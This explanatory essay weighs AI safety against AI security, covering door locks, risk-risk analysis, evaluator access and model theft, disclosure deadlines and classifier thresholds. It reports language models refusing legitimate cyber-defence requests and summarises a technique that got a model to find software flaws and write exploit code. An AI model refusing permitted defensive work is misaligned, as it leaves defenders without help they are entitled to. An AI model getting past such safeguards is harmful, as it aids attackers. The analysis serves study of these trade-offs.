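# Weighing AI safety against AI security: trade-offs and methods for deciding

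## Safety, security and how they conflict

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, especially unintended harm. AI security is the effort to protect those systems, and the people and other systems they affect, from deliberate attack. If a chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice because its training data had gaps, that is a safety failure. Security failures include a thief copying a company's model or a hacker planting instructions in a web page that the model will read.

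Developers and governments generally want less of both kinds of harm. But a measure that reduces one can increase the other, so someone has to decide how much of each to accept. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry faced this problem long before AI developers did, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

### What the two words cover

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. A safe system avoids unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and a secure one withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example, either noise or an attacker could corrupt a message that Alice sends to Bob. If Alice is worried only about noise, she can attach a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public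 formula. Bob repeats the computation, and if his result doesn't match, he knows that something went wrong. This doesn't work against an attacker, Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

Safety and security are harder to separate when a user asks a model for help with a crime and gets it, because the harm is deliberate but nobody has attacked the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey prepared with help from more than 100 experts, classes such cases as safety problems. It defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and reserves "security" for resilience to technical interference such as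 cyberattacks or leaks of source code.

The network equipment company Cisco (2025) observes that both terms "remain inconsistently defined" and defines safety very broadly, to include ethical, fair and transparent behaviour. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that the use of "safety" in AI has drifted away from safety engineering, where the international standard defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Under that definition, nobody can certify a model as safe in general, only a particular system in a particular use.

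In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They think many researchers would probably agree if asked, but in practice work with narrower ideas, treating safety as a matter of catastrophes from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves work on bias or privacy at the margin. The boundary matters to them because it affects which experts policymakers hear and how the field sets its priorities. But such a wide definition makes conflicts between safety and security easier to overlook, because protecting a model from attackers also prevents harm, and so much of security counts as part of safety.

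An earlier paper, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), sought common ground by comparing the two professions' practices rather than their terminology. Its framework has four dimensions: what each profession protects, whom or what it guards against, how it frames the problem, and how law and regulation handle it. Safety specialists protect the outside world from the system, mostly with accidents in mind, while security specialists protect the system from adversaries.

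The difference in framing matters most for decisions. Safety work usually tries to minimize a design's average loss over the situations that normally occur, while security work tries to minimize its largest loss over all the situations an attacker can bring about. Security work focuses on the worst case because, as Qi and colleagues explain, a fault that ordinary use triggers once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who has found it. This difference also explains some arguments in which people misunderstand each other. For example, critics of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, have pointed out that the bomb-making advice obtained this way was impractical. A security researcher can agree and still count the broken safeguard as a failure, because the same weakness would do more damage in a stronger model.

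Qi and colleagues draw a warning for AI governance from nuclear diplomacy. Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have one word for both safety and security, while American officials treated the two separately. The officials found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, which could expose weaknesses in American installations.

### Four relations, and dual use

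Industrial engineers distinguish four possible relationships between safety and security. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) traces the list to *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) and gives tighter definitions.

Under conditional dependency, one goal fails whenever the other does. An emergency shutdown mechanism for an AI system is a safety device, but Lin and colleagues note that it protects nobody if an intruder can disable it. Under mutual reinforcement, a measure for one goal also serves the other. Interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, helps developers find faults and can also help them notice that someone has manipulated the model. Kolb and colleagues remark that reinforcement often runs in only one direction,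 so "mutual" can be an overstatement.

Antagonism means that the requirements or measures conflict. Adversarial training is a well-documented case in AI. Developers train a model on inputs crafted to fool it, which makes it harder to fool but can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and so make it less safe to rely on. Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, is another case. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) summarises work by West and Aydin, who describe an "Alignment Paradox" because the training methods also give adversaries something to exploit. Interpretability can also create a conflict. An explanation that helps the developer find a weakness will help an attacker who reads it, so interpretability may strengthen or undermine security depending on who sees the results.

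Finally, independence means that neither goal affects the other. Encrypting stored conversations and teaching a chatbot to admit uncertainty are a plausible example. Kolb and colleagues require that the two undesirable events be statistically independent, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and that neither reinforce the other.

In older industries, much of the conflict between safety and security comes from procedure. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, list where it tends to arise. Security staff want to install a software patch at once, but safety rules require engineers to revalidate a critical system after every change. During an attack, security staff may want to switch off or isolate the affected machine, while safety engineers worry that a sudden stop is itself dangerous. Safety culture encourages people to publish accidents and near-misses, but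 publishing details of a recent security incident can help other attackers copy it. A given system may have none of these conflicts, but engineers can use the list to check for them.

Dual use, by contrast, describes an ability or technology rather than a protective measure. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. Export-control officials still use it for goods with both civilian and military uses. The broader sense, which matters most for AI, covers anything with a good primary purpose and a potentially harmful secondary one. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives a standard example, automated penetration testing, in which software probes a computer system for ways to break in.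 Defenders and attackers can both use it to find the same weaknesses, whether to repair or exploit them. A model that refuses all such requests therefore withholds help from both.

### The locked door

The textbook example of antagonism between safety and security is a door, because locking it keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. Kolb and colleagues modelled this example in almost every language in their survey, and the more rigorous languages show exactly when the two requirements conflict. In Alloy, a language for checking whether a set of rules can hold together, the rule that everyone can escape a fire violates the rule that burglars stay out, unless the building never burns. In Event-B, a language for developing provably correct systems, the two requirements are compatible only if a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time.

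The designer of an electric lock must choose whether to favor safety or security when the power fails. A fail-safe lock opens, and a fail-secure lock stays shut. Designers often connect a fail-safe lock to the fire alarm as well, so that the alarm releases the door. This protects the occupants, but it also lets a burglar open the door by setting off the alarm. Kolb and colleagues cite this trick as an instance of a common method of attack, in which the intruder deliberately triggers a response that engineers designed for accidents.

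These invented figures show what might happen in a year in 10,000 similar buildings, each with one kind of door.

| Door | Burglaries | Fires in which someone is trapped | Price per door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | 500 | 1 | €0 |
| Old bolt | 300 | 10 | €20 |
| Key lock, key needed on both sides | 100 | 10 | €80 |
| Fail-safe electric lock | 200 | 2 | €900 |
| Exit-only lock | 100 | 1 | €400 |

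If we ignore the exit-only lock and the prices, the old bolt is a dominated option. The key lock does better on burglaries and no worse on fires, so anyone who cares only about those two things has no reason to choose the bolt. The remaining options, the unlocked door, the electric lock and the key lock, form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on in one respect without doing worse in another. Choosing among them is a trade-off because none is best on both burglaries and fires. The frontier shows what each choice gains and loses, but people still have to judge whether the gain is worth the loss. Moving from the unlocked door to the electric lock prevents 300 burglaries and adds one fire with someone trapped. Moving from the electric lock to the key lock prevents only 100 more burglaries and adds eight more such fires.

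The figures also depend on the baseline, the situation an option is compared with. Compared with an unlocked door, the key lock prevents 400 burglaries and adds nine fires in which someone is trapped. It looks much worse to a building manager who already has electric locks, because switching would prevent only 100 burglaries and add eight such fires. Risk analysts call the added danger in a fire a countervailing risk, meaning one that a protective measure itself creates or raises.

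Adding back the exit-only lock, which opens from the inside with a push and from the outside only with a key, shrinks the frontier to a single point. This lock equals the best figure in both columns of harm, so it dominates every other door. It removes the conflict because the people fleeing and the burglar are on opposite sides of the door, and the lock can treat the two sides differently. In the models that found a contradiction, a door could be opened either by everyone or by no one. The conflict therefore came from a particular design, not from the goals themselves. If price is added as a third column, the unlocked door, the bolt and the key lock all return to the frontier because they are cheaper, and only the electric lock stays dominated.

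Before accepting a trade-off, it is worth looking for a design that serves both goals, as an exit-only lock does, though AI does not always offer one. A language model asked about a software flaw, for example, cannot tell from the words alone whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. Where no such design exists, Menon and Vidalis recommend defence in depth, meaning several overlapping layers of protection. The engineer settles the conflict in favour of one goal and adds another layer to make up for the loss on the other, such as locked rooms behind a fail-safe front door.

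The door figures in the table give only frequencies, but risk also depends on severity, and a burglary is usually far less severe than a death in a fire. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) likewise assesses it by how likely a hazard is to become real and how bad the result would be. Engineers commonly multiply probability by severity, a shortcut that Menon and Vidalis criticise because it assumes the two are independent. That assumption is often fair for accidents but can fail badly for attacks. Hanging a valuable painting in the hall, for example, makes a burglary both more costly and more likely without changing the chance of a fire.

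### Modelling accidents and attacks together

Most joint models start from fault trees and attack trees. A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top, such as a person locked in during a fire, and breaks it down into causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur (here, a fire and a locked door), and an OR gate means one is enough. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's steps, but the two treat probabilities differently. If something can go wrong in two independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the OR gate in a fault tree gives 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 19%, since either accident may happen. Attack trees usually take the maximum, 10%, on the assumption that an attacker picks the best route.

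Attack-fault trees combine attack trees and fault trees. From estimates of the attacker's skills and resources, analysts can compute how long an attack would take, what it would cost and how likely it is to succeed. They can also plot a Pareto frontier between such quantities, for example the likelihood of success at each budget. One weakness is that once the top event occurs, analysts can no longer tell from the model whether it was an attack or a failure.

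Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes (BDMP) also model changes over time. Each basic event has its own small model of states, such as a pump that is working or failed, or an attacker who is idle, trying or successful, and a change in one place can trigger a change elsewhere. The method yields the mean time until an attack succeeds, the probability of success within a given period and a list of the most likely sequences of events. In *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism*, Kriaa, Bouissou and colleagues (2014) first used it on a simple case to show how to decide when safety and security requirements conflict. They then applied it to a pipeline and its control system, ranking accidental and malicious risks together, but only those that lead to a safety problem. A theft of data that endangers nobody would therefore not appear in the ranking.

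Modelling tools have helped less with trade-offs than one might expect. Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 modelling methods and found no new measure of how safety and security interact. They also found no study that used Pareto analysis to weigh one against the other, although existing techniques would have sufficed. The case studies were small, and the largest BDMP example had 19 gates.

A later review from ETH Zurich, *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), covered 213 publications and found that the field is growing quickly, but that researchers study how security affects safety much more often than how safety affects security. An outside audit, for example, can weaken security by giving more people access to a model worth stealing. Researchers also concentrate on harmful effects and rarely analyse possible synergies, so the literature is a poor guide to how often safety and security conflict.

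## Measures that lower one risk and raise another

Health and environmental regulators have long dealt with protective measures that cause harm themselves. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), the policy analyst John Graham and the law professor Jonathan Wiener set out a method they called risk tradeoff analysis, which others call risk-risk analysis. They wanted decision-makers to estimate two things before acting: the target risk, which is the danger they are trying to reduce, and any countervailing risk, which is a danger the measure itself creates, such as the danger a locked door adds in a fire. They sorted trade-offs into four cases, according to whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

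| Case | Kind of harm | People affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A vaccine gives some patients the disease it should prevent |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Less chlorine in tap water means fewer cancers but more infections |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Airbags save adults in crashes but kill some children |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Cleaning up a toxic waste site spares its neighbours cancer but injures workers |

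The classification helps show which side effects people are likely to overlook. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, summarises its argument that regulators tend to disregard harms outside their mandate and harms to groups with no voice in the decision. A new risk is therefore easiest to miss when it differs in kind from the original and falls on different people. The same could happen inside an AI company if the team that invites outside testers is not held responsible when a model is stolen.

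*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) discusses all the examples in the table and proposes choosing the option with the largest value of ΔTR − ΔCR, where ΔTR is the fall in the target risk and ΔCR is the rise in countervailing risks. If the options differ in price, their prices are subtracted too. The doctors' maxim "first, do no harm" would require ΔCR to be zero, which would have ruled out airbags. By early 1997, according to US regulators, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, a net gain of 132 lives. But a net gain isn't enough reason to choose an option, since another may have a larger one.

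One response was to make airbags inflate less forcefully, a move along the Pareto frontier that spares some children but saves fewer adults. Graham and Wiener were more interested in "risk-superior" moves, which lower both risks by shifting the frontier itself. Putting children in the back seat and fitting airbags that adjust to the occupant both did this, as did the exit-only lock in the earlier comparison of doors. Wiener warns that such moves cost money to develop and that new trade-offs usually follow. For example, after Joseph Lister introduced antiseptics in the 1860s, the death rate from infection after amputation fell from 45% to 15% in one hospital, but the chemicals damaged patients' tissue. Surgeons later turned to sterilising their instruments beforehand.

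### The cockpit door

Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001 (Euronews, 2015). On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used such a door to lock the captain out, then flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The lock's designers had allowed for pilots who lose consciousness. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigators, a crew member in the cabin can type an emergency code, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody there responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. But a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so a pilot can refuse entry by moving a switch, which also disables the keypad for five minutes. The pilot can repeat this indefinitely, and the lock works the same way whether the pilot is protecting the passengers or trying to kill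 them.

According to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The buzzer sounded at 9:34:31. About a minute later, someone began knocking on the cockpit door.

Which of the four cases the cockpit door fits depends on how the analyst describes the harm. It looks like a risk offset, because hijackers and a suicidal pilot can both kill everyone on board. An analyst who counts attacks by outsiders and by employees as different kinds of harm would call it a substitution. Hijackers can also kill people on the ground, as they did in 2001, so some of the door's benefits go to people who never board the plane. The label doesn't settle whether to keep the door. The line between safety and security is also unclear here. Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between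 Safety and Security*, finds it strange that investigators treated the crash as a safety event, since the co-pilot caused it deliberately.

The BEA recommended no change to the door because it judged an attack from outside the greater danger. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," it said, according to FlightGlobal. An exit-only lock works on an ordinary building because the burglar is always outside. The investigators considered fingerprint readers, keys that pilots would take with them, and a door placed behind the front lavatory so that pilots would seldom need to go through it. They objected that each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. But moving the door behind the lavatory would be meant to improve safety while leaving security as it was, so the case against it has to rest on cost rather than on the lack of a security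 benefit.

European authorities instead recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, had no such rule before the crash, though some other airlines did. According to The Express Tribune, Germany's pilots' union opposed the rule because it believed the risks outweighed any improvement in security. The objection is plausible, since the rule gives more people access to the cockpit, and any of them could attack the remaining pilot. A remedy for a countervailing risk can have side effects too. Wiener describes similar chains in medicine. Surgery, for example, requires anaesthesia, which can cause heart failure, which then requires a cardiologist.

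### An argument against every precaution?

If nearly every protective measure has side effects, opponents of a measure can almost always point to one. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, object that analysts using the method look for side harms and ignore side benefits, which biases the result against regulation. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, were meant to reduce air pollution but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide.

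Rascoff and Revesz trace this bias to the method's history as a tool of deregulation. Where the law prohibited cost-benefit analysis, officials could use this method instead. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a workplace health rule, arguing that its cost would reduce workers' incomes and so harm their health. The office backed down after an outcry in Congress.

Another objection is empirical. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed commonly cited cases of risk-risk trade-offs and accepted only a few as real. In some, the supposed side effect never occurred, which is a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who predicts one. In many others, a safer alternative was available at the time. This second finding is a weaker objection, because a trade-off between the options people considered can be real even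 if they overlooked a better one. It suggests that they should have looked harder for a risk-superior move, as Graham and Wiener also advise.

Researchers also disagree about how often precautions are mistaken in the first place. Hansen and others counted only four cases out of 88 in which precaution had treated a harmless thing as dangerous. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

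In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) replies that the 1995 book also asked analysts to count side benefits, and that it criticised narrow thinking rather than regulation. His examples over the years have included police chases, prison sentences and wars, which deregulators rarely use as examples. He had also pointed out the opposite bias, in which analysts make pessimistic assumptions about the target risk but demand hard evidence of any side effect. This seems a good defence of the method as Graham and Wiener wrote it, but a weaker defence of how officials used it. The remedy is to look for options that nobody has yet proposed, add the side benefits, ΔSB, and choose the option with the largest ΔTR + ΔSB − ΔCR.

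### Evaluators and model theft

All four cases can arise in AI. A company that stored users' conversations to detect data theft would create a risk offset, because thieves would have another copy to steal. Outside evaluation is a harder case because the access that makes it useful also causes the side effect.

Evaluators with black-box access can only send a model prompts and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this misses too much. White-box access covers the model's internal activity and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Evaluators can then search much more efficiently for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or retrain a copy to see what abilities the safeguards conceal. They also want access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which Casper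 and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

Each kind of access gives thieves a target. The weights are the most valuable, since whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways of attacking them and recommends giving fewer people access, which conflicts with evaluators' need for it. Training documents can help a competitor who never obtains the weights. Even limited access can leak part of a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 by querying the public interface, which returned some numerical detail along with the text.

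If evaluators are looking for accidental faults, such as bad medical advice, theft is a different kind of risk, and the trade-off is a substitution to the extent that both risks fall on the public. If they are testing whether criminals could misuse the model, theft may lead to the misuse they hoped to prevent, so the trade-off is an offset. An evaluator with deep access may also notice weaknesses in the developer's security, which would be a side benefit of the kind Rascoff and Revesz describe.

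An invented example shows how the balance changes as more evaluators take part. Suppose a model has one serious fault, each evaluator independently has a 40% chance of finding it and a 1% chance of causing a theft, and a theft is five times as bad as missing the fault. The first evaluator raises the chance of finding the fault by 40 percentage points, the fifth by 5.2 and the sixth by only 3.1. The added risk of theft cancels out a little under 5 points each time, so the developer should stop at five evaluators. If a better arrangement cut the chance of theft to 0.1% per evaluator, nine would be worthwhile. Real evaluators often run similar tests, which makes the benefit of adding another fall faster.

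Under graded access, the developer lets most evaluators only query the model, lets a smaller group examine its internals through a controlled interface, and lets a few people work directly with the weights on the developer's premises. This reduces the number of people who could steal the whole model, but the developer decides who gets which level of access and might keep critics at the lowest.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, reduces the conflict more directly. The hardware keeps the enclave's data encrypted in memory and shields it even from the machine's administrator. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the tests, and both can verify cryptographically that the enclave is running only the code they agreed on. Only the agreed results come out, so the evaluation is more secure because the evaluator never holds the weights. It is also more trustworthy, since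 the developer never sees the test questions and so can't train the model to pass them.

For standard tests, an enclave comes close to being a risk-superior move. It is less suited to exploratory work, where each experiment depends on the last result and the two sides would have to keep agreeing on new code. Researchers have also broken enclaves by measuring side effects of computation such as timing, and detailed results can still reveal information about the model. Supervised access on the developer's premises may remain the better option for exploratory work.

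### Disclosing a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can publish it immediately, tell only the vendor, or tell the vendor and set a deadline for publication. Publication prompts the vendor to fix the flaw and users to protect themselves, but attackers also learn where to look. It largely transfers risk from users who install the fix quickly to those who install it late, who face more attackers than before.

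*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the deadline as a game between a public body and a vendor. The public body sets a protected period, T, during which the flaw stays secret. The vendor then chooses when to release a patch, τ. The cost of making the patch, C(τ), is higher the sooner the vendor finishes. Users' losses, L(τ, T), grow until the flaw is patched, and grow faster once the public body discloses it.

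The vendor bears only a fraction λ of its users' losses, for instance through damage to its reputation. In simplified notation, it therefore minimises C(τ) + λL(τ, T), while the public body wants to minimise C(τ) + L(τ, T). Because λ is less than 1, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, and the public body can hurry it by shortening T.

In an invented example, a patch finished in τ weeks costs the vendor €16 million divided by τ. Attackers who find the flaw on their own cause losses of €1 million a week. After disclosure, losses from attacks rise to €10 million a week. The vendor bears a fifth of all losses. With no disclosure deadline, it takes about nine weeks to finish the patch, although four would minimise the total cost. With a four-week deadline, it finishes in exactly four, because further delay would save it about €1 million a week in patching costs but add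 €2 million a week to its share of the losses. With immediate disclosure, it would finish in just under three weeks, but the total cost would be about €34 million, compared with €8 million under the four-week deadline, because attackers would know of the flaw the whole time.

A hypothetical emergency shows where the model is useful and where it is hard to apply. In this scenario, security researchers use AI to find two critical flaws in a free programming language that a large share of websites depend on, and word leaks before the patches are ready. Administrators fear that attackers using AI will exploit the flaws before they are fixed, and some large organisations limit access to their sites in the meantime.

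The model handles some of this well. If researchers can use AI to find a flaw, attackers probably can too, so secrecy protects users less. In the example, raising the losses before disclosure from €1 million to €4 million a week cuts the best deadline from four weeks to just under three. If AI also cuts the cost of writing patches to a quarter, the best deadline falls to about ten days. Arora, Telang and Xu also allow for workarounds, such as limiting access to a site. These permit a shorter protected period, but they can increase the total harm if the users who apply them leave others more exposed. A large broadcaster can restrict its site for a few days more easily than a small shop that depends on its site can.

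Other features of the case fit less well. No public body controls T once word has leaked. The language is free, so lost sales put little pressure on its developers. The figures above also assume that a patch ends the losses. In practice, attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong, and every site stays vulnerable until its administrator installs it. Arora, Telang and Xu let the share of users who install a patch depend on its quality, but the speed of installation would probably matter more in a case like this.

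### Explanations, documentation and research

Publishing information about an AI system can lower one risk and raise another even when it reveals no specific flaw. In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen note that transparency was the most common principle in a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, but that developers may have to weigh security against it. They describe an attack that did demonstrable harm, in which people made small changes to posts about COVID-19 to get them past Facebook's filters. A full public explanation of how such a filter works would help users whose posts it wrongly blocks, but it would also help people who spread disinformation and so harm their readers. This is a risk transformation, because the new harm is of a different kind and falls on different people.

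Only six incidents met all of Tuovinen and Halunen's criteria. They concluded that the problem was small at the time, though they expected they had missed some cases. Their search is now three years old and provides little evidence about attackers with current AI tools.

Safety documentation has the same problem. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limitations and test results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers have adopted such documents unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A thorough list would help regulators and customers, but it could also give attackers ideas.

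*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publication helps defenders more than attackers. Publication tends to favor defenders if attackers would soon have learned the same thing anyway, or lack the skill to apply it. For defenders to benefit, they have to pay attention and put resources into a solution, and an effective solution has to exist and be cheap enough to spread. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a vendor can usually write a patch and distribute it over the internet.

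Publishing a weakness may help defenders less in AI research than in computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their optimism about openness from computer security, where defenders can usually repair what a publication exposes. If a paper explains how to generate persuasive fake messages, the weakness is in human judgement, which can't be patched. Even for a single jailbreak, defenders' ability to fix it can depend on how the model was released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update the safeguards for every user at once, but it can't recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

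Progress in AI since 2020 has made secrecy less valuable, because attackers can rediscover more weaknesses on their own, but it has also made publication riskier, because they need less skill to turn a published description into a working attack. The effect will vary with how quickly defenders can respond, so a general rule for or against publication seems hard to justify. A developer can often publish the type of weakness and the remedy while giving the working attack only to regulators and other developers. This preserves much of the public benefit for as long as outsiders find the missing details hard to reconstruct.

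## Safeguards that block attackers and defenders alike

A company that runs a model on its own servers can decide request by request what to answer, which gives it more control than a researcher who publishes a flaw and cannot choose who reads about it. The company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also add a classifier, a smaller model that screens users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Either safeguard can miss a malicious request, which helps an attacker, or block a legitimate one (a false positive), which may leave a defender without help. Adjusting how strict a safeguard is reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better safeguard.

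### When blocking pays

Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, judging by everything the safeguard can see. Let H be the harm that follows from answering a malicious request, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Answering then causes an expected harm of p × H, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The developer should block when

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as p > C / (C + H). If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should block only requests that are more likely malicious than not. If answering an attacker is 50 times as bad as refusing a defender, the threshold falls to 1 in 51, so it makes sense to block a request that is 98% likely to be innocent. A false positive is therefore not always a sign that the safeguard is badly made.

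Whether a whole filter is worth having also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are malicious. In a hypothetical case, one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the rest. A million requests would then divide as follows.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 990 | 49,950 |
| Answered | 10 | 949,050 |
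| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The filter catches nearly every malicious request, yet 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate, because legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones. It prevents 990 harmful answers but wrongly refuses 49,950 requests, so it is worth using only if one malicious answer does over 50 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. If one request in 100 were malicious, that ratio would only need to exceed five.

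A filter that passes this test may still be too strict. Suppose a looser setting blocks 95% of malicious requests and only 1% of legitimate ones. The strict setting blocks 40 more malicious requests but also 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 999 for each extra malicious request. If answering a malicious request is 200 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, both settings are better than no filter, but the looser one is better than the strict one.

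The figures also apply to each request separately. If each malicious request had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who reworded it 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, and a developer can suspend accounts that keep triggering the filter. Even so, a filter that blocks 99% of malicious requests could be much less effective against a persistent attacker. Legitimate users can also reword their requests, so some wrongful refusals do little harm.

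### Refusals in a student competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 exchanges between students and language models at the competition. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal was a false positive. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

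Refusal rates varied greatly by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against intruders) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. But the words alone don't explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained statistical models to predict which prompts the language models had refused. A predictor that used a numerical representation of a prompt's meaning ranked a refused prompt above an answered one about 83% of the time. A predictor that used only the presence of attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation did so 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The language models had apparently learned to avoid anything close in meaning to a harmful request, as a defender's questions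 about an attack are bound to be.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were on the defending team or otherwise authorised, against 11.6% of prompts without such a claim. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the prompts to remove the claims, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, since a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, and the researchers do not report rerunning the original wording.

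Campbell and colleagues regard this as a failure to take authorisation into account, but under the blocking rule it could be partly reasonable. A claim of authorisation should lower p only if legitimate users make it more often than attackers do. Anyone can claim to be authorised, and attackers have a strong motive to, so a claim that nobody can check deserves little weight and might even count against the user. Defenders would gain more from a way to prove who they are than from models that accept every such claim.

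Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching the replies for set phrases, then checked 200 replies by hand. The search counted half of these as refusals, while the human readers counted 35%. They conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow, because the checked sample evidently contained a far higher proportion of refusals than the full set. In the sample, about a third of the replies that the search flagged were not refusals, while about one in 20 of the rest were. If the same proportions held across all 2,390 exchanges, the two errors would roughly cancel and the overall rate would still be about 12%. The rates for particular tasks are less certain. For example, one of the search phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful explanation of malware might well include.

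A more basic limitation is that the study included no malicious requests, so it measured how often models refuse defenders but not how often they help attackers. A model that refuses 20% of defenders and 95% of attackers may be preferable to one that refuses 7% of defenders and 10% of attackers, but the study's results could not show this.

### Fable 5's safety margin

In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is notified. This makes a false positive less disruptive than an outright refusal, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that it had set them cautiously and that they would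 catch some harmless requests.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, as well as ambiguous and clearly harmful ones. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, so a user who succeeds with one may get an answer to a request in the margin rather than to a harmful one. The simple blocking rule doesn't account for this benefit because it is applied to each request separately and ignores users' attempts to find the boundary.

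The same post describes a new classifier that Anthropic introduced when it restored access to Fable 5, which it had withdrawn because of a US export-control order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic does not say how many more.

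Anthropic reported that the gain was small, since weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the extra harm from answering these particular requests, H, was close to zero, and the blocking rule gives little reason to accept more false positives in order to stop them. A better justification for accepting more false positives would be that someone might have extended the technique to reach more dangerous abilities.

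The 5% figure counts every session in which a safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly, and a session can contain many requests, so it is not an error rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom probably have no reason to ask about hacking or viruses. If security work made up 2% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of them and the average could still be below 5%.

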